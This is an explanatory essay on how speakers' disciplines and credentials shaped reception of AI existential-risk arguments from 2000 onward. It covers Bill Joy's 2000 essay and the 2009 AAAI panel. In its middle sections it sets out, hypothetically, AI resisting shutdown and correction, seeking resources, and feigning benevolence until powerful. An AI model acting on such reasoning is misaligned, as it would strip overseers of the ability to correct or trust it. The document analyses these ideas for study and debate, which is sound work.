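# How the discipline of the speaker shaped the reception of AI risk arguments, 2000 to 2026

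## The argument, the disciplines and how to separate a speaker's standing from the evidence

The AI risk argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people may pursue goals we did not intend and resist correction, with catastrophic results. It concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The people who made the argument publicly between 2000 and 2026 included computer scientists, self-taught writers, philosophers, physicists, machine learning researchers (who build systems that learn from data), company heads and Nobel laureates. Audiences took some of them seriously and dismissed others. It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from the speakers and how much from their evidence, because AI systems grew far more capable in the same years that more eminent people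 took up the warning.

A messenger effect occurs when an audience accepts the same claim, backed by the same evidence, more or less readily depending on who makes it. This does not prove that the audience made a mistake. Most people trust a doctor over a neighbour about a rash, and they are right to. It is hard to tell that kind of trust from deference to prestige.

### The argument in five steps

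Versions differ in vocabulary and emphasis, but most contain these steps:

1. People can build machines that outperform them at nearly all intellectual work, and some developers are trying to.
2. Such a machine will act on whatever goals its design or training gave it, and those may differ from the goals its makers had in mind.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged and gains resources. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and correction.
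4. A system more capable than people could succeed in resisting them.
5. Unless its makers get the goals right, or find a reliable means of control, before they build it, the result could be extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

A critic can reject any step. Some doubt that machines will reach that level, or think the date too remote to matter. Others expect training to convey human intentions well enough, doubt that AI systems will pursue lasting goals, or think that intelligence alone does not confer much power. Many versions of the argument involve superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Many also include an intelligence explosion, a supposed runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines. The five steps do not depend on such an explosion, though it would leave people much less time to notice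 and fix an error.

The main ideas are older than the field's modern methods. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) came close to the second step in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He imagined a war-gaming machine that won on points while its country failed to survive, because its rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) added the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so the same premises could support haste as well as caution. All three were distinguished mathematicians, but none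 had an example of a machine more capable than people.

### What a name adds to a message

Psychologists use the term source credibility for how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured its effect when the message stays the same. Students in a Yale history course first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer handed them booklets of four short articles, on the sale of antihistamines without prescription, the feasibility of an atomic submarine, the blame for a steel shortage and the future of cinemas.

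Each article had a version for and a version against, both using essentially the same facts. Each version ended with the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most did not. For the submarine article, the sources were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of the students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*. The researchers tested the students' opinions and factual recall immediately after the reading and again four weeks later.

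| Result | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change towards the article, at once | 23.0% of cases | 6.6% of cases |
| Net opinion change after four weeks | about 12% | about 14% |
| Facts correct out of four, at once | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Facts correct out of four, after four weeks | 2.58 | 2.67 |

The students learned the same facts from both kinds of source. The source's name affected whether they accepted the conclusion, but that effect had gone after a month. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because readers gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it, so their resistance to a distrusted author wears off.

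The study was small, with only 61 students attending all three sessions and 244 readings of an article. No booklet carried an unsigned article, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from Oppenheimer's name raising agreement and how much from *Pravda*'s lowering it. The effect varied widely by topic. The immediate gap was 36 points on submarines, while on cinemas a gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* did. Hovland and Weiss also cautioned that the effect of a name may not fade where people cannot think of an issue without thinking of a particular speaker, a caution that matters for AI.

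Audiences also look for more than expertise. Reynolds (2010), in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, observed that a statement at odds with the speaker's broader outlook can reach people who would otherwise ignore it, and gave the programmer Bill Joy's critique of technology as an example. This makes some sense, because a person who warns against their own trade has less obvious motive to exaggerate.

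### Who counts as a specialist

Scientists influence whom the public treats as an expert. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the ways they separate science from other activities. He expected to find it when a profession expands into territory that others claim, when it keeps authority to itself by calling rivals "pseudo" or "amateur", and when it protects its independence by blaming outsiders for the bad consequences of its work.

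One of Gieryn's cases is the quarrel between anatomists and phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists read character from the bumps on a person's head. Their leader, George Combe, held that anybody could check their claims, and the anatomists replied that only specialists could. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed phrenological questions into its debates. Physiologists still adopted some phrenological ideas, but they never accepted Combe as a colleague.

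The anatomists who rejected phrenology had careers to protect, but phrenology was still false. Accusing critics of boundary-work therefore doesn't settle whether the claim they excluded is true. It is a reason to check whether critics of AI warnings answered one of the five steps or only questioned the speaker's right to discuss them. One response to check is the 2009 panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American learned society for AI.

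It is sometimes fair to question a speaker's standing to discuss AI risk arguments. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) takes the chemist Linus Pauling as a leading example. Pauling had won two Nobel prizes before he promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer and colds, and medical researchers who ran studies did not find the promised effects. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that this skill transfers poorly between fields. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skill does transfer somewhat between closely related fields. Historians of other periods read documents from the American Revolution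 better than high school students did, though specialists in American history did better still.

Many questions are what Ballantyne calls "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Questions about the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period are an example. An expert who faces a hybridized question can learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or make only a conditional claim about what follows if the other field establishes a particular point.

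Critics have questioned both the boundaries and the remedy. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the borders of expertise, which turns Gieryn's point against Ballantyne. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that they must also know whom to defer to and on what.

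The steps of the AI risk argument call for different kinds of expertise. The first is partly a forecast, and skill at building AI is not the same as skill at predicting when it will reach a given level. On the second, people who train AI systems have evidence that others lack. The third is an argument about goals and means, which philosophers, economists and decision theorists are trained to judge, although without knowledge of real systems they can assert it only conditionally. The fourth draws on computer security and politics. A machine learning researcher who dismisses the third step may therefore be as far outside their expertise as a physicist who predicts when AI will reach a given level.

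The balance among these disciplines has also shifted. In 2000 nobody had a system on which to seriously test the second and third steps. Once such tests became possible, the researchers who ran them had evidence that a philosopher reasoning from general principles did not.

### When deference is reasonable

A listener who cannot check an argument can still look for evidence about which speaker to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The arguments can help even a listener who does not fully understand them. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the listener has some reason to think that the first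 knows more.

To work out how far a speaker's opinion should move a listener, Goldman compares two probabilities: that the speaker would hold the opinion if it were true, and that the speaker would hold it if it were false. Suppose a listener gives the AI danger a 5% chance of being serious. A specialist would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.2 if it is not. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance at

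(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14.

In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be serious in 50, and the specialist would warn in 30 of them. The specialist would also warn in 190 of the other 950, so 30 of the 220 warnings would be correct, or about 14%. A speaker who warns with probability 0.5 when the danger is serious and 0.4 when it is not would give 25 correct warnings and 380 false ones. That speaker's warning should raise the listener's estimate of the probability of serious danger from 5% to only about 6%.

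The specialist's warning counts for more because the specialist is three times as likely to give it when the danger is real as when it is not, while the other speaker is only one and a quarter times as likely. The speaker's fame does not enter the calculation. The same rule applies to reassurance, so if the specialist looks into the matter and gives no warning, the listener's estimate of the danger should fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

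Agreement among experts is harder to weigh. If a second specialist, equally good at telling real danger from false, independently reaches the same view, the 14% rises to about 32%. If the second would agree with the first whether or not the danger is real, it stays at 14%. Goldman concludes more generally that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many they are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle does not always hold and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If followers chose carefully whom to follow, their number is some evidence in the leader's favour. Both considerations apply to a letter with hundreds of signatures.

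The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 are invented, and a real listener needs a source for such figures. Goldman thinks track records may be the best one. A layperson who cannot check an eclipse forecast in advance can easily check it on the day. Listeners cannot test the conclusion of the AI risk argument this way, because by the time it had come true it would be too late to adjust anyone's trust. They can score only smaller, earlier predictions, such as when AI systems will manage a given task.

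A speaker's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a researcher whose grants depend on the field's reputation has a motive to play the danger down, and a writer known for warnings has a motive to play it up.

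### When the argument replaces the speaker

Deference matters less once listeners can judge the argument for themselves. Screening off is what happens when, once the evidence itself is known, the speaker's identity adds no further information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, explains the idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences, with a garden sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Knowing only that it is night, you might give the pavement a 9% chance of being slippery. Knowing that the sprinkler is on, you would say 90%, and learning that it is also night would not change your answer. Night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and the good arguments persuade experts. A listener who has the whole argument no longer needs the expert's opinion as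 a clue to it:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

This holds only if the listener can follow the argument. People who can't follow a technical argument do better to rely on the speaker's authority. Yudkowsky also concedes in his essay that authority always carries some weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because some inferences depend on judgment that takes decades to acquire. Yudkowsky had a stake in the conclusion, since he had warned about AI from outside the universities, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

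Screening off gives a rough test for the influence of prestige. A listener who cannot assess the five steps can reasonably move from 5% to 14% on a specialist's word, but one who fully understands them and still finds them much more convincing from a Nobel laureate is mostly responding to the prize. Audiences usually fall somewhere between these cases. A journalist, for example, may be able to judge the third step but cannot check the second.

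### Three imperfect comparisons

Hovland and Weiss could change the name attached to a text while keeping the text the same. The history of AI warnings offers no comparison that well controlled, but three come close.

One comparison is between different speakers who make the same argument at about the same time. The state of AI is then the same for all of them, so a difference in reception suggests a messenger effect. But they never make exactly the same argument. A long book and a newspaper column may share a conclusion, but the book contains more of the reasoning and the column reaches more readers.

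Comparing speakers of equal standing who disagree also helps separate standing from evidence. If two equally decorated researchers take opposite sides, their standing can't explain why an audience believes one over the other. Listeners may be responding to the evidence, or they may be siding with whichever expert already agrees with them. The researchers may also differ in how well they know each of the five steps.

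The remaining comparison is between the same people's views before and after new evidence appears. Their disciplines and reputations stay roughly constant, so a change of mind is more likely to reflect the evidence. But a researcher who grows worried after trying a new system may also have heard that month that a respected colleague was worried. Repeated surveys of machine learning researchers cover many more people, but those who answer differ from those who do not, which distorts the results (a selection effect).

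## Bill Joy's essay of 2000: a famous computer scientist from outside AI

Bill Joy wrote much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that helped to run the early internet, and later co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. By 2000 he was Sun's chief scientist and had co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology, but AI was not his field. That April, the magazine *Wired* published his 20,000-word cover essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, in which he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms) could drive humans to extinction.

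### What Joy took from Kurzweil and Moravec

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction. This time he took it seriously, partly because he respected Kurzweil, so the identity of the speaker probably helped to produce the essay.

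Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It quoted a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began handing friends the book and watching them discover who had written the passage. This was similar to Hovland and Weiss's experiment, though Joy never said whether the name changed anyone's opinion.

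Joy's essay drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec's account of how humans could die out. When the isthmus of Panama rose, mammals from North America displaced nearly all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output.

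Joy's own contribution was to link the three technologies through self-replication. A robot or microbe that copies itself can spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups could also misuse these technologies, since they would need knowledge more than rare materials. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous, and his main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

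Joy's evidence about AI was mostly a forecast of computing power. He had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, persuaded him that this rate could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and this seemed to make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it was a small step from such a robot to a "robot species" that made improved copies of itself.

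Joy had helped to design three microprocessor architectures, so he could speak about chips with authority. He was open about lacking that authority on how fast chips might lead to intelligent machines. He described himself as "more a computer architect than a scientist", and wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

Joy's essay also left out part of the AI risk argument. He defended the first step, that people can build machines that outperform them. For the second, that a machine's goals may differ from its makers', he offered only his experience as an engineer who had tried for 20 years to make computers reliable and had not succeeded. He omitted the third step, later defended by other writers, that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to resist correction. Humans lose control through dependence in Kaczynski's passage and through economic competition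 in Moravec's.

### What AI could do at the time

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil reported that he had talked with a German speaker through software that recognised, translated and spoke each side's words, though imperfectly. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disagreed with him about what such systems showed. Dertouzos answered that his laboratory's programs understood speech only within a narrow subject, such as the weather or airline bookings, and that nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would come.

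Brown and Duguid (2000) argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that robots could not learn in any significant way. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. No system in 2000 could have shown whether an AI would resist correction.

### How far the coverage rested on Joy's position

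Markoff (2000) wrote in the *New York Times* on 13 March, as the magazine went on sale, that such warnings were not new but had until then typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. He described Joy as a leading computer researcher "breaking ranks" with an optimistic industry. He gave only one sentence to Kurzweil, Moravec and the historian George Dyson, who had all recently published books on the subject.

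Other outlets made the author part of the news. The Globe and Mail's headline, *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000), gave Joy's standing but not his name, and the story called the warning "all the more disturbing because of the author's credentials". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) listed the software he had written before calling the essay a landmark. Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, mentioned in a reply that CNN had interviewed Joy. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), a collection of readers' letters, the editors quoted a London *Times* report that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

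Some readers objected to this. In *Bill Joy*, a post to a futurists' mailing list, Fehlinger (2000) asked when Joy had acquired the public standing that made Einstein the right person to write such a letter. Postrel's *Joy, to the World*, a hostile review in *Reason* magazine, called him a "techno-celebrity" and the perfect authority to book on television.

Joy's essay differed from the books he drew on in more than its author's reputation. Kurzweil and Moravec broadly welcomed the future they described, while Joy wanted to prevent it. He also warned of engineered plagues, demanded a stop to research, and had a magazine cover. Brown and Duguid pointed out that *Wired* had spent most of a decade promoting digital technology, so the publication was as surprising a source as the author. But reporters themselves gave Joy's credentials as the reason for alarm, so it is fair to conclude that the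 credentials explain much of the response.

### Why a technologist's warning carries extra weight

Joy's eminence was only part of his appeal, since many eminent people in the industry were saying that all would be well. He surprised people by disagreeing with his own side, which is why Reynolds used him in 2010 as an example of how the messenger can be as important as the message. Reynolds noticed that Joy's essay, by then ten years old, was the only cautious item on the reading list for that year's Singularity Summit, a gathering of people interested in superhuman AI.

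Goldman's comparison of probabilities explains why this can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being serious, and a lifelong critic of technology would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it is serious and 0.8 if it is not. The critic's warning should raise the listener's estimate to only 5.6%. A technologist who dislikes giving warnings might warn with probability 0.3 if the danger is serious and 0.05 if it is not. That warning should raise the same listener's estimate to 24%, even though the technologist would fail to warn about most serious dangers.

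The low figure of 0.05 depends on the technologist being able to tell a real danger from a false one. Reluctance to warn is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong about a field they don't know, and Joy did not know AI well.

The warning must also run against the speaker's own interests. Richard Wallace, who had built the chat program Alice, told Wired that he found Joy "slightly disingenuous", because most people in robotics and AI were barely making a living and bad publicity would frighten off their investors. Joy's company, Sun, sold servers and software, so giving up robotics would have hurt Wallace's colleagues far more than it hurt Joy. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, had by contrast spent his career on the technology he warned about.

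Selection also affects which technologists the public hears from. Among 200 technologists with the habits just described, about ten would warn even if the danger were not serious, and one is enough for a newspaper story. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer and friend of Joy's, told Markoff that very few technologists tried to look at the whole picture and that most who did were optimists. A reader who hears only from a technologist who warns should therefore give less weight to how surprising the warning seems.

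### Replies that granted his standing

Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, a post much like Joy's, and Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They called Joy "awe-inspiring" and wrote that "all need to listen", but they rejected his reasoning. They argued that Joy could see the technology coming but not the courts, governments, markets and protest movements that shape what becomes of it. In the 1950s forecasters had promised a nuclear plant in every home, but public opposition, regulation and treaties had greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable barely a year before Joy wrote, but by the spring of 2000 their makers faced consumer boycotts.

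They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, of treating every step after the first as trivial. One of their examples was Joy's leap from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added the case of R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Langer predicted in 1940 that uranium would power homes and cars, but his knowledge of physics did not help him foresee what society would do with it.

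This answers Joy's claim that the new century had "no brakes" well. It is weaker against the full AI risk argument. Boycotts and regulators act on companies and need time to work, and a machine able to resist correction might not leave enough time. Joy had not made that argument, so his critics had no reason to answer it.

Peter Trei, a software engineer at the security company RSA, thought the essay deserved attention but did not agree with it. In March, Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged a mailing list to take it seriously because Joy was "not a nut" and had "reputation capital to burn". By July, in a letter in *Wired*, he was calling the essay "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter control over everyone else.

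### The charge that he had not done the reading

A different sort of critic attacked Joy's standing to speak on the subject. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) came from the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. It was written by a philosopher and accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about people who had studied these questions for years. In Gieryn's examples of boundary-work, established scientists keep amateurs out, but here a member of a small movement outside the universities treated one of the best-known figures in computing as the amateur.

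The complaint had some basis, since Joy seems to have come to the AI literature recently and to have known little of it. But he had cited Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler at length. The critic also misreported the essay's opening, naming Moravec instead of Searle in the conversation that set Joy thinking. Joy had expected to be told that experts had already written about all this, and he answered by asking whether any of it had reached people. That is a reasonable defence of popularising an argument, but it does not show that the argument is right.

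The Extropy essay was closer to Joy's on the danger itself than the tone suggests. It ranked runaway AI well above genetic engineering as a threat and granted that people must keep working on it. It objected to relinquishment, which it called unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it, and unethical because it would hold back cures for disease.

### What AI researchers made of it

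The reply most directly about AI came from a graduate student with none of Joy's fame, who was studying intelligent systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Letters to the Editor*, Davies (2000) addressed the weakest point in Joy's essay. He pointed out that much of the latest AI research did not even use the full power of existing computers, and argued that a poor understanding of how intelligence works was holding the field back. If so, a millionfold increase in computing power by 2030 would not by itself produce an intelligent robot.

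More senior researchers said similar things at a Stanford symposium that April, where Joy spoke to a packed hall with an overflow room. In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, csy, an attendee, reports that John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process modelled on natural selection), observed that software had not kept pace with chips. Holland expected intelligent machines eventually but not by 2100, and used the board game Go to show how a problem can outgrow any gain in computing speed. John Koza, who worked on related methods, thought instead that much more computing power was needed. The specialists doubted the timescale but disagreed about the obstacle. Nobody on the panel thought intelligent machines impossible, but the organiser admitted having invited no serious naysayers.

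Their doubts were reasonable given the evidence in 2000, but expertise in building AI did not make their forecasts reliable. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program trained with a great deal of computing power, beat one of the world's best Go players.

Moravec accepted Joy's forecast but was not alarmed by it. *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) quotes him as saying that turning into robots was "both inevitable and desirable". Five years later, an AI researcher argued in a keynote at an AAAI symposium that the AI and robotics part of Joy's case failed, and that people should fear what humans might do with robots more than the robots themselves.

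### Attention without a research programme

Outside AI the response was warmer. *Wired* printed letters from 85 readers in July, and a forum post, *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), expressed disappointment that most were favourable. The magazine had chosen the letters from a larger number, so they are a poor guide to opinion. Supporters often agreed with Joy about biology. They included two Nobel laureates, the chemist Harold Kroto and the physicist Mel Schwartz, but neither mentioned AI. Schwartz's examples were cloned animals and the prospect of immortality. Rich Gold of Xerox's research centre worried about genetic engineering and found robots "less worrisome".

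Those who praised the article did not always agree with Joy, even on that point. Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington, called it "extraordinary" in *Wired*. In the *Seattle Times*, Lazowska (2000) asked only for a vigorous debate, and noted that few people had wanted to restrict software even after programming errors in radiation machines killed patients. Joy told Chaudhry that the industry had shown no broad concern and that "ordinary people seem more able to get the point".

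The essay prompted some plans. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which Joy had approached, told *Wired* that it would organise serious studies of the issues he had raised. Larry Smarr, a computer scientist in San Diego, wanted a meeting like the one at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. No research programme on controlling AI seems to have grown out of either proposal. Joy left Sun in September 2003. That December, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss's interview with him in *Wired*, described the essay as "a Cassandra cry". AAAI did not convene AI researchers at Asilomar to discuss such warnings until 2009.

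## The AAAI panel of 2008–09: AI researchers judge warnings from outside their field

In the years after Joy's essay, writers outside the AI profession worked on the step he had left out, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to resist correction. The most persistent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no degree. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2008 AAAI set up a panel of leading AI researchers to consider such concerns, and in 2009 its chairs reported that the panel was sceptical. The members had far more standing than the people who were worried, but the chairs published very little of the reasoning behind this view, so readers had to decide how much weight to give the members' standing alone.

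### What the outsiders had published

The outsiders made much of their case on blogs. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes the longest exchange, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everybody else behind. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, thought this unlikely. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky), he said that innovation mostly comes in small gains that leak from one team to another, so no team gets very far ahead.

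Some of the work did reach academic publishers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a summary of the institute's position, cites two chapters that Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also relies on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by Stephen Omohundro, a former professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which was not one of the main AI conferences but a new meeting for people who wanted to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

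Omohundro asked readers to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess. More computing power would improve its play, so it would gain from breaking into other machines. These aims follow from the chess goal and the ability to plan, so nobody has to program them. But the reasoning applies only to a system that weighs the consequences of its actions and can represent that people might switch it off. No chess program of 2008 did that, so nobody could test the prediction.

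Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought the danger lay in an AI's indifference to people, not in a "robot rebellion", which they dismissed as science fiction. They thought an AI might have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to survive. An unsafe AI might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful, so early tests would falsely reassure its makers. They thought a treaty restricting AI, which Joy's essay had led some people to want, would be hard to enforce and would sacrifice large benefits. Instead they proposed research on AI whose benevolent goals would stay fixed while it rewrote its own code. They were not confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but they could not rule it out.

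Kurzweil was much better known than any of them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he projected trends in computing power far into the future and welcomed the result. Yudkowsky did not accept this method. In a paper printed in the same volume as his debate with Hanson, he recalled asking Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power growing at the same pace even after machines had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought faster researchers should produce faster progress. People who associated "the singularity" with Kurzweil therefore missed that the outsiders disagreed with each other.

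### "He doesn't have a PhD!"

In December 2008, Yudkowsky complained in *Is That Your True Rejection?* that people who found superintelligence too strange to believe often cited his lack of a doctorate as their reason. Some then advised him to get one so that others would listen. He called this a bad reason to get a PhD and, as his title suggests, doubted that the missing degree was their real objection.

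Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed with him. In the comments on *Is That Your True Rejection*, Hanson replied that a doctorate, and the opinions of people with doctorates who had reviewed the claims, "can certainly be relevant". Another reader thought scientists could not disprove the idea of superintelligence but had nothing to discuss either. A third described scientific training as building careful models and then watching nine out of ten fail when tested. This is a better objection than his lack of a doctorate, because Yudkowsky had no way to run such a test, although neither did anyone who rejected his conclusions.

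Yudkowsky also lost support because of his manner. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* expressed the same concern about extinction, but also disappointment at his remark that he did not yet know of anybody else who could take over his project if he died. Readers could not check such a high estimate of his own importance, and a degree would not have restored their trust.

These complaints come from people who read blogs about superintelligence. Most senior AI researchers had probably never heard of him, as Yudkowsky himself believed.

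### The panel and its findings

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, all prominent in machine learning or neighbouring fields. The panel did not include anyone from the Singularity Institute, or Kurzweil, Omohundro or Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the word "singularity". Its instructions were to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and to address "the myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety.

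The panel's members talked by email and telephone for several months before nineteen of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, and after Joy's essay Larry Smarr had wanted computer scientists to hold a similar meeting.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report dated August, described the work of three subgroups:

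- **Pace, concerns and control.** This group considered the intelligence explosion and loss of control.
- **Shorter-term challenges.** Its subjects included privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and the use of AI by criminals or hostile governments.
- **Ethical and legal issues.** Its members asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and what happens to people who deal with machines that simulate feelings.

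The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about the outsiders' main claims: an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Its members also agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to reduce unexpected behaviour. The Singularity Institute wanted similar research on machines that rewrite themselves.

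Some panelists went further and asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. They thought technical work would help people estimate how likely each kind was. This request is in tension with the plan to reassure the public, because it is hard to be confident that an intelligence explosion is unlikely before agreeing on what the term means.

### Whose worry it was

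Horvitz and Selman attributed the concern almost entirely to people outside the profession. They mentioned "lay people", science fiction writers and futurists who focused on radical outcomes, and a sense of urgency among "non-experts". The only recent advocate they named was Kurzweil, as an example of the utopian view. They pointed to popular novels and films for the fear of losing control.

That list is incomplete. AAAI's instructions to the panel had named the statistician I. J. Good as the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the report does not mention him, Omohundro or Bostrom. The chairs said that the panelists had reviewed "prior writings" on the subject, but not which ones. A reader would not have learned that anyone with academic training took the danger seriously, or that the more careful people warning of it also rejected the robot uprisings shown in films.

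This resembles the boundary-work that Gieryn described. AI researchers also had an obvious interest in reassuring the public, to avoid opposition to their field. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food.

But much of the description was accurate. Most people who knew of runaway AI in 2009 had heard of it from films or from Kurzweil, and the panel was asked to respond to public anxiety. Outsiders can also be wrong, as the phrenologists were. The wording is a problem only if it replaces an answer to the argument.

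### The reasons they gave

Horvitz and Selman gave one substantial reason for calm by comparing AI researchers' situation with that of biologists in 1975. The biologists had suddenly gained a new power to alter genes and had already halted some experiments. AI, by contrast, had progressed steadily, and its researchers openly called the pace "somewhat disappointing".

This was reasonable to say in 2009. The *Times* reported, as a sign of progress, a robot that could open doors and find an electrical socket to recharge itself. Researchers who built such machines knew how far their robots were from human abilities, and their opinion on this deserved weight. That opinion bears on the first step of the AI risk argument, that people can build machines that outperform them, and mostly on when they could do so. The chairs did not object to Omohundro's claim that a capable system would have reasons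 to resist shutdown.

Goldman's comparison of probabilities shows that a layperson could learn little from the rest of the verdict. No one had a system on which to test the second and third steps, so even eminent panelists would have seen much the same evidence in 2009 whether or not the danger was serious. As an invented example, suppose a listener gives the danger a 5% chance of being serious, and the panelists would express scepticism with probability 0.7 if it is serious and 0.9 if it is not. Their report should then lower the listener's estimate only to about 3.9%.

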